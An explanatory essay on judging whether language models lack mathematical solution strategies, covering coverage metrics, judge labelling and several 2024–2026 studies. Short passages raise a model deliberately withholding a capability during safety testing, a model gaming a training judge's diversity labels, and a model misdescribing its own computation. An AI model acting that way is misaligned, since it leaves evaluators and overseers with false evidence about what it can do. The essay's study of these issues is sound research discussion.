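# Inferring what a model lacks from the solution strategies it never uses

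## What does it mean that a model never uses a strategy?

Researchers who compare large language models' mathematics solutions, computer programs and plans with those of people sometimes find a method that people use and a model never does. The model may lack the method, but several other things can also keep it out of the model's answers, and the right response depends on the cause.

A counting problem from the AMC 10, an American school competition, illustrates such a gap. The task is to find how many different towers 8 cubes high a child can build from 2 red, 3 blue and 4 green cubes, with one cube left over each time. *Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the known human solutions into two groups.

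One group splits the problem into cases by the colour of the leftover cube. If it is red, the tower holds 1 red, 3 blue and 4 green cubes, which can be stacked in 8!/(1!3!4!) = 280 orders. (8! is 8 × 7 × … × 1, and the division removes orders that differ only by swapping cubes of the same colour.) A leftover blue cube gives 8!/(2!2!4!) = 420 towers and a leftover green cube gives 8!/(2!3!3!) = 560, for a total of 1260.

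The other group needs no cases. If the leftover cube goes on top of the tower, each tower of eight corresponds to exactly one arrangement of all nine cubes, and removing that cube gives back the tower. This one-to-one matching, called a bijection, means there are as many towers as arrangements of nine cubes, 9!/(2!3!4!) = 1260.

Yang and colleagues count these as two strategies because each solution is built on a different decisive idea. Differences in wording, algebra or the order of the calculation don't make a new strategy. When they gave the problem to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, one of its solutions started from all 3⁸ = 6561 ways of colouring eight positions and subtracted those with too many cubes of some colour. They classed this as casework because it still divides the towers by which colour is overused, even though it looks unlike either human solution. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the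 bijection.

Suppose another model answers this problem many times, always correctly and always by cases. What can we infer about that model and the bijection?

### Where a model's answers come from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It takes in the prompt, which is all the text it has received, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A separate procedure converts the scores into probabilities and usually draws the next token at random according to them. That token is added to the text, and the cycle repeats. Because of the random draws, the same prompt can lead to different complete answers, each of which is called a sample. An answer that happens to open with "Case 1: a red cube is left over" will probably continue as casework.

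For the cube problem, a model therefore has a probability distribution over methods. Its default strategy is the one it produces most often when the prompt names none. Each strategy the model has, default or not, has a use rate, which is the probability that it appears in one sample under a given prompt. A use rate can be low enough that the model seems to lack the strategy. If the bijection has a use rate of 5%, there is about a 60% chance that it appears in none of ten independent samples.

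Training sets these probabilities, usually in stages. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. That text may well have included the bijection, since Art of Problem Solving's *2019 AMC 10A Problems/Problem 17*, a public web page, lists it as the first solution under the name "Clever Bijection". Yang and colleagues also warn that pretraining data may have included such solutions. Total ignorance of the idea is therefore a somewhat less obvious guess for this problem than for an obscure one. The model could still be ignorant of it, because training on a page doesn't guarantee that a model learns to use the idea in it.

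In preference tuning, which comes later, people or a model used in their place rate answers, and training makes the kind of answer they rate higher more probable. If raters find a list of cases easier to follow than a clever bijection, casework becomes more common, even though nobody intended to discourage bijections.

Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic checker tests the model's answers and training rewards those that pass. A checker that tests only for 1260 rewards both strategies equally. But training can only reward answers the model produces, so a strategy that starts out common gets more reinforcement than a rare one, and the gap between them can grow.

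### What could keep the bijection out

Given this machinery, a run of answers that contains only casework has at least nine possible explanations:

- The model never learned the idea.
- It has the idea and would use it on other problems, but nothing about this one brings it up.
- It cannot carry the idea out. It sometimes starts on a bijection and makes a mistake, and the attempt vanishes from the record because the evaluators count only correct solutions.
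- It could give either solution and favours casework.
- The prompt steered it, for instance by including a worked example that goes case by case.
- Training narrowed its habits, so that an earlier version of the same model would still have produced the bijection now and then.
- The evaluators drew too few samples.
- The model's internal computation used the idea and the written answer doesn't show it.
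- The model withheld the idea: it can produce the bijection, and its training or its situation led it to keep the bijection out of a test.

Several of these can be true at once. Training may produce a preference for casework, and a prompt may then strengthen it.

Sampling is the easiest of these to check, and it affects the results. Yang and colleagues gave the same models 20 of their problems again with the same prompt. DeepSeek's model produced 28 of the 55 human strategies in the first run and 36 across both runs. An evaluator who stopped after the first run would have recorded eight strategies as missing that the model produced in the second.

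There is also some reason to think a model might use an idea without writing it down. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) discusses an experimental model that can refine its internal state many times before it writes anything. In one test sentence, someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few rounds of refinement, the model favoured "jars" for the blank. After more rounds it favoured "glow sticks", which is correct, without writing any reasoning in between. A change in unwritten computation can therefore change the answer, so the text of a solution is an incomplete record of how a model reached it. This doesn't show that any model has counted towers by bijection without writing it down.

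Withholding is far-fetched for cube towers, but it becomes a serious possibility when the missing strategy is dangerous and the test result decides what happens to the model.

### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists have long dealt with a similar problem in people. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) recounts that in 1965 Noam Chomsky separated a speaker's competence, an idealised knowledge of a language's grammar, from performance, the imperfect use of that knowledge in actual speech. For example, someone who gets lost partway through a long sentence still knows the grammar.

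Millière and Rathkopf restate the distinction between performance and competence so that it applies to models without assuming that they know things as people do. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a nervous student who fails an exam may have known the material. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers are quick to suspect that a model with good results lacks competence, but much slower to suspect that a model with bad results has it.

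As evidence for the neglected direction, Hu and Frank (2024) tested in two ways whether models track grammar. They asked models which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and they also compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the sentences. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, so the explicit question had added a difficulty. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) goes further and suggests that, if the distinction between competence and performance applies to models at all, these probabilities are the natural place to look for competence, and prompted behaviour is performance. For the cube problem, an evaluator with access to a model's probabilities could measure the probability it assigns to a written-out bijection without waiting for it to produce one. But a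 model might assign a high probability to a good proof that it could not come up with, so a high probability would be only a hint.

In another of their examples, humans beat models at matching verbs to distant subjects in deeply nested sentences. Lampinen (2023) noticed that the humans had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. After he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the humans or better. Comparisons of strategies have a similar mismatch. The human solutions to a competition problem come from many contributors, and Yang and colleagues' main comparison sets these pooled solutions against one answer from each model to a prompt that asks for several strategies.

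The closest example to the cube towers comes from small networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Nanda and colleagues (2022) found that such a network could already contain a general method for the task while answers it had memorised earlier still caused errors on new sums. Zhong and colleagues (2023) found fully trained networks that ran more than one algorithm for the same task in parallel. So a network can contain a method that its output reflects poorly or not at all, at least in networks small enough for researchers to analyse in detail.

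These cases all start from a failure, but the model that counts by cases gave the right number of towers. The task didn't require the bijection, so leaving it out is weaker evidence of missing competence than a wrong answer would be. Millière and Rathkopf also warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", their term for denying a system's competence because it works differently from people. A model with a reliable, general way of splitting a count into cases is competent at this kind of counting, whether or not it also has the bijection.

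### What it is to have a capability

Settling that separate matter requires knowing what it means to "have" a strategy. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer an account that fits this case well. Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it tried. More exactly, there must be some set of background conditions (a prompt, a sampling procedure and so on) under which the model reliably succeeds at X, across many instances of the task, whenever aiming at X is the best explanation of its output.

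Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test for "trying", so the word implies nothing about intentions here. An output counts as an attempt at X if it changes when the evaluator alters something that matters to X, and stays the same when the evaluator alters something that doesn't. The test is meant to exclude successes that come from luck or memory. For the bijection, replacing the cubes with coloured flags on a pole would be an irrelevant change, and shortening the tower to seven cubes would be a relevant one. The shorter tower leaves out two cubes, and if their colours differ they can go on top in either order, so the matching is no longer one-to-one. The right answer drops to 805. A model that still gave 9!/(2!3!4!) = 1260 would be reproducing the trick from memory.

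In the procedure that Harding and Sharadin build on this, the evaluator first discards every output that isn't an attempt at X and then measures success among the rest. If X is "count the towers by bijection", every casework answer is discarded, and for the model imagined above nothing remains. The capability is therefore untested, whether the model gave ten such answers or a thousand. The answers do show how seldom the model tries a bijection under that prompt, which is worth knowing but is different from how often it succeeds when it tries.

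Harding and Sharadin argue that for most abilities, preference tuning changes how often a model tries, but not whether it would succeed if it tried. They point out that a little further training undoes the tuning and that a suitable prompt can get around it. By the same reasoning, tuning could stop the model from using the bijection in any ordinary answer without removing the capability.

Their account is less convincing in the extreme case, as they acknowledge. If tuning worked so well that no prompt brought out an attempt, most people would say the model had lost the ability, even if "it would succeed if it tried" remained true. To fix this, they consider requiring that the attempt be practically available to the model, and measuring availability by how probable the attempt is. The use rate then becomes part of what it means to have a strategy. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026),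 a paper on RLVR, defines capability by probability alone. A task is within a model's capability if the chance of success exceeds a set threshold, and out of reach if the chance is practically zero. A strategy that turns up once in several hundred samples would fall in the wide band between the two.

The usual way to make a model try a strategy is to ask for it, but a request like "match each tower with an arrangement of all nine cubes" gives away most of the solution. A model that succeeds after this request can carry out the bijection, but it may not be able to find it unprompted, which for many purposes is the more important ability. Anyone who claims that a model lacks a strategy should therefore specify whether they mean that it can't find the strategy or that it can't carry it out.

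One problem is also too few to show that a model lacks a strategy. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a consistent pattern over groups of similar test items, and treats a single failed item as an observation that isn't yet a diagnosis. Likewise, a model that never uses a bijection across fifty problems suited to one is much more likely not to know the technique than a model that counts one set of towers by cases.

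### Why the answer matters

Predicting where a model will fail requires knowing whether it merely favours casework or lacks the idea of the bijection. With three colours, casework takes three short calculations. With twenty colours and one cube left over, it takes twenty, any of which could go wrong, while the bijection still takes one. A model that favours casework on small problems might switch when there are many cases, or could be told to, but a model without the idea will keep adding up cases and will have no other method to try on problems where casework is hopeless.

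Yang and colleagues argue that a system that guides students has to recognise the different approaches they take. Suppose a student writes "put the ninth cube on top" and gets stuck. A tutor that only uses casework in its own solutions might still follow the idea and help the student finish it, or it might steer the student back to the three cases as if the idea were a mistake. Those solutions don't show which it would do, because following someone else's idea is easier than producing it. A better prompt may be enough to fix a tutor that can follow the idea, but one that can't needs training.

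The reason a strategy is missing matters most when people hope the model lacks it, as with a way around a security control. A developer may cite the strategy's absence from tests as evidence that the model is safe to release. But if the model uses the strategy only rarely, was given prompts that didn't elicit it, or deliberately withheld it, the strategy can appear for the first time after release, when far more people are sampling from the model with prompts that no evaluator tried.

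## How are a model's solutions matched to reference strategies?

To claim that a strategy is missing from a model's answers, an evaluator needs a list of strategies and a way to recognise each one. Both require judgement, so two evaluators can disagree about whether the same answers contain a given strategy.

### From written solutions to a coverage figure

In *Rewarding the Rare*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the procedure with human judges to 20 problems from the AIME, the exam that strong AMC students take next. In one problem, triangle ABC is inscribed in a circle, with AB = 5, BC = 9 and AC = 10. The tangents to the circle at B and C meet at D, and the line AD crosses the circle again at P. The task is to find AP, which is 100/13.

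They began by collecting human solutions from textbooks, contest notes and online repositories, usually three to five write-ups per problem. Next they merged write-ups that shared a core plan, and what remained was the reference set. For the triangle it has five strategies:

- **Power of a point.** Find AD with the law of cosines, find DP from the rule that DB² = DP × DA, and subtract.
- **Similar triangles.** If M is the midpoint of BC, triangle ABP has the same shape as triangle AMC, so AP = AC × AB/AM = 10 × 5/6.5.
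- **A larger triangle.** Extend AB and AC until D is the midpoint of a side of a bigger triangle, find AD as a median, then get DP from the same rule and subtract.
- **Ptolemy's theorem.** Apply a formula that links the sides and diagonals of a four-sided figure inscribed in a circle, using the fact that PC is twice PB.
- **Trigonometry.** Work from the circle's radius and the angles at its centre.

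They then drew 32 samples from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and discarded the wrong answers. They assigned each correct solution to the reference strategy whose plan it followed, and counted a strategy once however often it appeared. Only the power of a point and Ptolemy's theorem turned up. Coverage is

coverage = |S_model ∩ S_ref| / |S_ref|

where S_ref is the reference set, S_model is the set of strategies in the model's correct solutions, and the bars count members. Here that is 2/5, or 40%.

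The figure depends on how the evaluator samples. Hu and colleagues drew many answers with one solution each, whereas Yang and colleagues asked for several strategies in a single answer, so 40% in one study isn't comparable to 40% in the other. The figure also depends on what counts as correct. Yang and colleagues judged the argument separately from the final number, because a model can reach the right number through a circular or broken argument. An evaluator who checks only the number will credit the model with strategies it can't carry out.

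### Labelling by text distance

Sorting solutions by hand is slow, so many researchers have a computer measure how different two solutions are. It can count the word pairs they share, or it can compare their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The researchers then treat solutions that are far apart as different strategies.

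Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, tested whether that works. They define approach-level diversity as variation in the underlying strategies among correct solutions to the same problem. Two solutions take different approaches if they differ meaningfully in their mathematical tools (algebra or geometry, say), how they set the problem up (defining a new function or substituting directly), or their viewpoint (coordinates or pure geometry). Differences in wording, notation, layout and level of detail count as surface-level diversity.

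For human labels, two people with at least a bachelor's degree in an engineering-related field judged whether the solutions in each of 80 pairs took the same approach. The pairs were correct model-written solutions from 20 problems. The two judges agreed on 80% of the pairs overall, and on 91% in algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability. Two people flipping coins would agree half the time, so 67% is not much, and problems like the cube towers fall in one of the categories with low agreement.

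Judged against these labels, the usual distances could make different strategies look similar and the same strategy look different. This is partly because nearly every solution to a problem contains the same material, such as the restated conditions and the set-up. In the median problem, the average word of a correct solution appeared in about 61% of all the correct solutions, so the strategy could have little effect on the distance. Rewording was a bigger problem. When Lee and colleagues had solutions rewritten with the approach unchanged, light edits such as turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0 put same-approach pairs further apart than pairs with different approaches.

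In a larger test, the distances were used to judge which of two sets of four solutions contained more approaches. They did well when one set had one approach and the other had two, but much worse at telling two approaches from three, or three from four. Noticing that a varied collection lacks one strategy is much more like these harder comparisons. Using a language model to break each solution into steps before comparing them did no better on pairs of solutions than counting shared word pairs.

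### Labelling by a language model

A language model can also read the solutions and group them by idea. Lee and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for this. It grouped up to eight solutions at a time, then grouped one representative from each group. In early trials with a plain instruction, it separated solutions too readily, for instance over notation or an extra checking step, so the final instruction told it to merge solutions whenever the difference was unclear.

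The judge matched the human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs, while the two people agreed with each other on 80%. But the judge did much worse on the pairs they disputed. It matched 62 of the 64 labels on which both people had agreed, and only 6 of the other 16, which Lee and colleagues had settled themselves. A second judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, also scored 85% overall, matching 57 of the agreed labels and 11 of the disputed ones. Sixteen pairs are too few to rank the judges, but two judges with the same overall score can still disagree about the borderline cases on which a claim of absence may rest. The instruction to merge also makes one kind of error more likely. The judge may group a rare strategy with the model's default because the two are similar, and the evaluator will then record the rare strategy as missing.

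Some evidence suggests that the judge's distinctions matter mathematically. Lee and colleagues gave small models plans that GPT-5.2 had classed as different approaches, and took a majority vote over 16 solutions. With Qwen2.5-3B, the vote was right 58.1% of the time when all 16 solutions followed one plan and 64.9% when they were spread over four, although the individual solutions were equally good on average. This is probably because solutions with the same plan tend to share mistakes. If the plans had differed only in wording, spreading the solutions over them should have made little difference.

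Yang and colleagues gave their two AI coders, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, the harder job of matching each solution to a named strategy in the reference set. The coders chose the same strategy for 85.4% of 924 solutions, and people settled the disagreements. People also checked 261 solutions on which the two coders had agreed, and gave the same label to 84.7% of them.

One of their published examples seems to contain such an error. The problem asks for the area where two triangles inside a hexagon overlap. GPT-5.4 cut the overlap into a central triangle and three smaller ones and added up the areas. Both coders classified this as "geometric transformation", and the final label was the same. The reference set describes that strategy as reshaping the whole figure into a simpler one that keeps the ratios of areas. The solution contains no such transformation, and the reference description of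 ordinary decomposition includes exactly this kind of cut. If the label is wrong, GPT-5.4 received credit for a strategy it hadn't used. Labelling errors can therefore hide the absence of a strategy, as well as make a strategy the model did use appear absent.

### Labelling by a program

For some tasks, a program can decide whether two solutions are the same. In the puzzle of placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, a program can compare two finished boards square by square without error. It can also store the complete reference set, because the puzzle has exactly 92 solutions. A program can't compare proofs this reliably or store a complete reference set of them.

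The program can track the wrong differences, though. A square-by-square comparison counts a rotated board as new, and treating rotations and reflections as the same reduces the 92 solutions to 12. More seriously, the finished board doesn't show how it was found. One solver may have placed queens row by row and backed up at each conflict, while another started from a random board and repaired it. If both arrive at the same board, the program counts one solution and misses the difference in strategy. A model that always produces the same board may therefore not lack any strategy for finding solutions.

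Comparing computer programs raises a similar problem. Running two sorting programs on the same lists shows that both sort, but not whether they use the same algorithm. Comparing their source code can make two copies of one algorithm look different if the variables have been renamed. One measure that Lee and colleagues tested is like comparing source code, but for mathematics. It extracts every equation from a set of solutions and computes the share that are unique. It counts y = mx + b and mx − y + b = 0 as two equations, although they describe the same line. The measure had the same weakness as the text distances once both sets contained several approaches.

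### When surface variety hides a narrower range

Choosing the wrong label can reverse a conclusion about training. Lee and colleagues used RLVR to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Some runs rewarded only correct answers. Others also rewarded variety, measured by wording, equations or the distance between embeddings.

They then had the GPT-5.2 judge group the correct solutions by approach and calculated the expected number of approaches among 16 of them. This count needs no reference set. For the 3-billion-parameter model, it was 2.30 before training and 1.79 after ordinary RLVR. With the variety rewards it ended between 1.52 and 1.88, so they did little or nothing to prevent the loss. Repeating the training with three random seeds gave similar results, and the larger model also lost approaches in every run.

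Meanwhile, the runs that rewarded varied wording and equations maintained variety in both. Late in training, wording became more varied, and about 81% of that increase came from solutions with the same approach becoming less alike. An evaluator who relied on text distance would have concluded that the model's range of strategies was intact.

However, the count can fall without the model losing an approach. Suppose a model gives 64 correct solutions, 62 by casework and 2 by a bijection. A random sample of 16 will always include casework. The chance that it includes no bijection is (48 × 47)/(64 × 63), or about 56%, so the expected number of approaches is 1 + 0.44 = 1.44. If the model used the same two approaches equally often, the expected number would be almost exactly 2.

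Lee and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for approaches that a Qwen model, acting as judge, labelled as distinct. In one such run, the number of distinct approaches fell by 18% according to the Qwen judge and by 38% according to GPT-5.2, which was not used in the training. The model had apparently learned to write solutions that the Qwen judge labelled as distinct but GPT-5.2 did not. An evaluator should therefore avoid labelling a model's solutions with the same judge that was used to train it.

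### How finely to divide strategies

Even a perfect judge needs a rule for how different two solutions must be to count as separate strategies. In the cube problem, Yang and colleagues filed GPT-5.4's subtraction method under casework. In their notes, they also treat counting by complement and generating functions (which encode the choices as the terms of a polynomial) as versions of casework. That leaves two strategies, so a model that only ever lists the three cases has a coverage of 1/2. If an evaluator counted complement counting and generating functions as separate strategies, there would be four, and the same answers would have a coverage of 1/4, with three strategies missing instead of one.

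Elsewhere in the same collection the division is much finer. An AIME problem asks for the smallest m such that m⁴ + 1 is divisible by 17², once the solver has worked out that 17 is the relevant prime. One number whose fourth power plus one is divisible by 17 is 8, so a solver can try m = 8 + 17k. Multiplying out (8 + 17k)⁴ + 1 and dropping every term divisible by 17² leaves

8⁴ + 1 + 4 × 8³ × 17k,

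which is divisible by 17² when k = 6, and that gives m = 110. Hensel's lemma, a standard theorem about such problems, leads to exactly the same equation for k. Yet the reference set lists "binomial expansion" and "Hensel's lemma" as separate strategies. A model that always cites the lemma is missing the binomial expansion on paper, though it solves the same equation.

Yang and colleagues define strategies separately for each problem, which is sensible because "casework" can be the whole idea in one problem and a detail in another. But as a result, coverage averaged over many problems mixes coarse divisions of strategies with fine ones.

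Two of Hu and colleagues' problems show how much coverage can depend on how finely solutions are divided into strategies. In the triangle problem, the power-of-a-point solution and the larger-triangle solution both find AD and then subtract DP. If the subtraction is the decisive idea, they are one strategy, and coverage rises from 2/5 to 2/4. The effect is larger in a problem about colouring the 12 unit segments of a 2 × 2 grid so that each small square has two red and two blue sides. As written up, three of the four reference strategies sort the colourings by the number of red interior segments and reach the same sum, 1 + 16 + 48 + 16 + 1 = 82. The original Qwen model used one of these three and scored 25%. After training that rewarded rare strategies, it used all three and scored 75%. If those three count as one strategy, both versions of the model score 50%, so the apparent gain on this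 problem depends entirely on how the evaluators divided the solutions.

The practical remedy is to decide how to group solutions into strategies before looking at the model's answers, and to report whether a strategy is still missing under a coarser grouping. Yang and colleagues revised a few of their groupings after model solutions revealed distinctions or equivalences they had overlooked. That probably improved the groupings, but it also let the model's answers influence the standard used to judge them. If a strategy is absent under every reasonable grouping, there is much better reason to ask whether the model has it.

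### Whose strategies are in the reference set?

A reference set contains only the strategies that people wrote down and the evaluator collected. In one of Yang and colleagues' problems, someone starts at 0 on a number line and takes a step right or left on each of eight coin tosses, and the solver must find the probability that they reach 4 at some point. All four reference strategies split the successful paths into groups, for example by the number of heads, and count each group.

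Gemini 3.1 Pro used the reflection principle instead. If a path reaches 4 but finishes below it, swapping left and right for every step after it first reaches 4 gives a path that finishes above 4. The swap is reversible, so there are equally many paths of each kind. Nine paths finish above 4, so nine reach 4 and finish below it. Another 28 finish exactly on 4, which makes 46 successful paths out of 256, or 23/128.

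This is a textbook technique for such problems, but it was not in the reference set. A model that used only this technique would have zero coverage on this problem and would appear to lack four strategies. Across the 80 problems, the four models together produced 50 valid strategies that were missing from the reference set, none of which count toward coverage. The human solutions score 100% by construction because they define the set. Adding the models' valid strategies to the set would expose gaps in both the human and the model solutions.

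An incomplete set can also make a model look better than it is. If contributors posted only the popular solutions, a model that knows only those will score well, and nobody will notice that it lacks the obscure ones. When the set holds only one strategy, as it does for some problems Yang and colleagues deliberately included, coverage can only be 0 or 100%.

Some problems can be solved in only a few ways. Lee and colleagues found at least three workable approaches for only 0.7% of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, compared with 48.6% in the much harder OlympiadBench. GPT-5.2 proposed the approaches, and the researchers kept those that a smaller model could carry out, so the percentages depend on both models' abilities. Still, a model that always uses one method on most simple word problems is probably using the method anyone would use.

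Suppose five people each posted a different one of the five solutions to the triangle problem. Together they cover 100% of the solutions, but each person has shown only 20%, so the Qwen model, at 40%, has shown twice as much as any of them. Contributors to a public page also have a reason to avoid repeating what is already there, so the page will tend to be more varied than a random sample of people's first attempts.

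Pooling also increases coverage for models. The four models that Yang and colleagues tested each covered between 46% and 69% of the reference strategies, and together they covered 81%. Comparing one model with a whole community therefore can't show whether the model has a narrow range of strategies or covers fewer because it is a single solver.

Evaluators need to compare models with both individual people and pooled communities. To find out whether a model's range is unusually narrow for one solver, they should give individuals the same problems, the same request for several strategies, and a comparable number of attempts. To find strategies that people know but models in general do not produce, it is better to compare a pooled community with a pool of models. Published solution pages can supply the community's strategies, but they can't show how many one person would have found.

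### The written method and the internal one

All of these labels describe the text of a solution, but the model may have computed the answer by a different method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku internally adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and combining the two gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. An evaluator who labelled that explanation would have recorded carrying as the model's strategy and the method it actually used as missing.

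The gap is probably smaller in a long solution than in a sum that the model does in one go. A model that writes down 280, 420 and 560 before adding them can refer to those numbers when it produces the total, so the written cases may well help determine that total. It is much harder to tell from the text how the model came to count by cases, because it may have considered or discarded a bijection before writing the first word.

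## Which reference strategies do models leave out?

Human contributors to the Art of Problem Solving website posted 217 distinct strategies for the 80 competition problems that Yang and colleagues studied. Four leading models, each asked for several strategies per problem, together produced 175 of these and left out 42. Yet each model solved at least 95% of the problems when asked for just one solution.

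### Competition mathematics

The problems come from the AMC 10, the AMC 12 (its counterpart for older students) and the AIME. Yang and colleagues gave each problem to each model with two prompts. One asked for a solution, and the other asked for multiple distinct strategies without saying how many. They measured coverage using the responses to the second prompt.

To check the reference set, two pairs of coders independently sorted the human solutions to 30 of the problems by strategy. After the researchers matched the different names the coders had used, the coders agreed on 93.3% of the decisions about whether a strategy was present.

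| Model | Solved, one solution requested | Solved, several requested | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 97.5% | 59.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.8% | 96.2% | 59.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 86.2% | 46.1% |

Claude's coverage is low partly because it gave no correct answer to 11 problems when the prompt asked for several strategies, so nothing it wrote for them counted. If those problems had the average number of reference strategies, they account for about 30 of the 117 that Claude missed. Gemini solved all 80 problems under the same prompt but still missed 67 strategies.

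A model can also use a reference strategy but get no credit for it because of a mistake in its answer. On the problem about two overlapping triangles in a hexagon, Claude tried to subtract the corners of one triangle. It reached the correct area, 15√3/32, but after a muddled check it ended with 3√3/8. The coders recognised the reference strategy but marked the solution invalid, so the attempt did not count towards Claude's coverage. Another reference strategy cuts the hexagon into 48 identical triangles and counts the 15 that lie in the overlap, which leaves much less arithmetic to get wrong.

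Yang and colleagues report the largest gaps in geometry and number theory. But they measure a gap by comparing the total number of valid strategies a model produced with the number in the reference set, so a new strategy can make up for a missing one. Counting only the reference strategies gives a different picture:

| Field | Reference strategies | Average coverage per model | Missed by all four | Valid strategies outside the set |
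|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 37 | 72% | 1 | 3 |
| Probability | 39 | 67% | 7 | 16 |
| Number theory | 45 | 59% | 8 | 4 |
| Combinatorics | 43 | 50% | 11 | 20 |
| Geometry | 53 | 49% | 15 | 7 |

Combinatorics, the mathematics of counting arrangements, is almost as weak as geometry by this measure. The models left out 11 of its reference strategies but contributed 20 that aren't in the reference set. In combinatorics the models mostly seem to have different strategies from the human contributors, while in geometry they have fewer. Yang and colleagues excluded geometry problems that come with a diagram, but kept problems that require the solver to picture one. A model that works only in text can't sketch the figure as a person can, so some geometric ideas may have been harder for the models to find, though the comparison doesn't test this explanation.

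Models produce some of the missing strategies when sampled more, as DeepSeek's rerun on 20 problems showed. Yang and colleagues then ran those problems, four from each field, a third time. The four models' separate counts of distinct strategies added up to 144 after one run, 167 after two and 177 after three. By then Gemini had produced 39 of the 55 reference strategies for these problems, or 71%, and DeepSeek had produced 38. On the full set of problems, with one run each, DeepSeek had trailed Gemini by ten percentage points. A ranking of models by coverage may therefore depend on the number of runs. Even after three runs, Gemini had not used 16 of the reference strategies, and the second rerun added far fewer strategies than the first.

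The main comparison has other limits, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge. It used one answer per prompt, usually with the provider's default settings, and token budgets differed between models, so some may have been able to work longer on a problem. If the models trained on the public solutions, they probably covered more of the popular strategies as a result, and the gap could be wider on new problems.

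From these counts, Yang and colleagues infer that the models fall short of people in "strategic flexibility". But they observed only which strategies the models offered in a few answers to one prompt. In their discussion of limits, they are careful to present the results as behaviour under default settings, not as an estimate of the diversity the models could attain.

### Insight and brute force

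Coverage treats all strategies alike, but people who worry about missing strategies usually mean clever ones. Han, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Creativity or Brute Force?*, looked for these in puzzles from Braingle, a brainteaser website. They took the 250 maths puzzles and 250 logic puzzles that users had rated hardest and removed the ambiguous ones, which left 242 maths and 236 logic puzzles. Each puzzle has a human solution to compare with the models' answers.

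Han and colleagues call a step creative if it brings an insight that makes the puzzle much easier, for example by exploiting a constraint or borrowing an idea from another field. Routine calculation, trial and error, and working through every possibility are rudimentary steps. By this definition, most steps in the human solutions are rudimentary too. Maths solutions average 6.4 steps, of which 2.0 are creative, and logic solutions average 8.6, of which 2.4 are creative.

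The models Han and colleagues tested, which included OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, often found insightful solutions. In other cases, a model used brute force on a puzzle where the human solution relied on an insight. Han and colleagues regard this as less sophisticated reasoning, because brute force becomes useless when there are too many possibilities to try. They suggest that training may be responsible, since it typically rewards correct final answers and gives no extra reward for elegant solutions.

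That explanation doesn't require the model to lack the insight. Han and colleagues point out that people also guess and check when they are stuck, and that a model can do this far more easily. For a model, trying a thousand cases may simply be a good way to solve the puzzle. The comparison probably also favors the human solution unfairly, because someone who publishes a puzzle usually knows the trick it was built around.

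One prompt told the models to reason rigorously and discouraged brute force and guesswork. With this prompt, o3 solved 79.6% of the maths puzzles, the same share as without it, and its score on the logic puzzles rose from 68.4% to 71.2%. The scores don't show whether o3 followed the instruction or ignored it. If it followed the instruction, it could do without brute force and lose no accuracy.

The puzzles that the models failed give better evidence of missing ideas. A hint written for each puzzle raised o3's maths score from 79.6% to 82.8% and DeepSeek-R1's from 66.8% to 72.4%. Han and colleagues conclude that the models had missed some necessary insights. They also found that models given a high-level outline could correctly solve some of the hardest puzzles they had failed, so the main obstacle on those puzzles was finding the idea rather than carrying it out. This evidence doesn't extend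 to the puzzles that models solved by brute force.

Brute force and insight can also be hard to tell apart in practice. In a well-known puzzle, a chessboard is missing two diagonally opposite corners, and the solver has to determine whether dominoes that each cover two adjacent squares can cover the rest. They can't, because the missing corners have the same colour and every domino covers one black square and one white one. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Kargupta, Li et al., 2025) compares a person who explained this aloud in 166 tokens with DeepSeek-R1, which took 7,632.

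DeepSeek-R1's reasoning trace, the working it writes before its answer, starts by giving the squares along the diagonal alternating colours, although they are all the same colour. It eventually raises the possibility that the two corners are the same colour. It ends with an argument about whether a square's row and column numbers add up to an odd or even number, which is the colouring argument in different notation. But it also states that the board still has equal numbers of black and white squares, which contradicts that argument. An evaluator could reasonably record the colouring strategy as present or as a failed attempt, but recording it as absent would be wrong, even though most of the trace looks like enumeration.

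### General habits of reasoning

Kargupta and colleagues mainly compare broader habits. They drew 28 "cognitive elements" from research on human thinking, such as breaking a problem into parts, working backwards from the goal, checking a step, generalising from a case, and assessing one's own knowledge. Two solutions built on different ideas can contain the same elements, so these aren't strategies in the sense of a decisive idea. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marked where each element appeared in each trace, using instructions that the researchers had refined against human annotations.

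The first version of the study, from November 2025, covered 171,485 traces from 17 models, along with 54 recordings of people thinking aloud. In a smaller comparison annotated by hand, people assessed their own knowledge in 49% of traces, and models did so in 19%. Abstraction was strongly present in 54% of the human traces and 36% of the model traces. Models worked backwards from the goal more often than people did. The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think*, a press report on this version, mistakenly reports the opposite of that last result.

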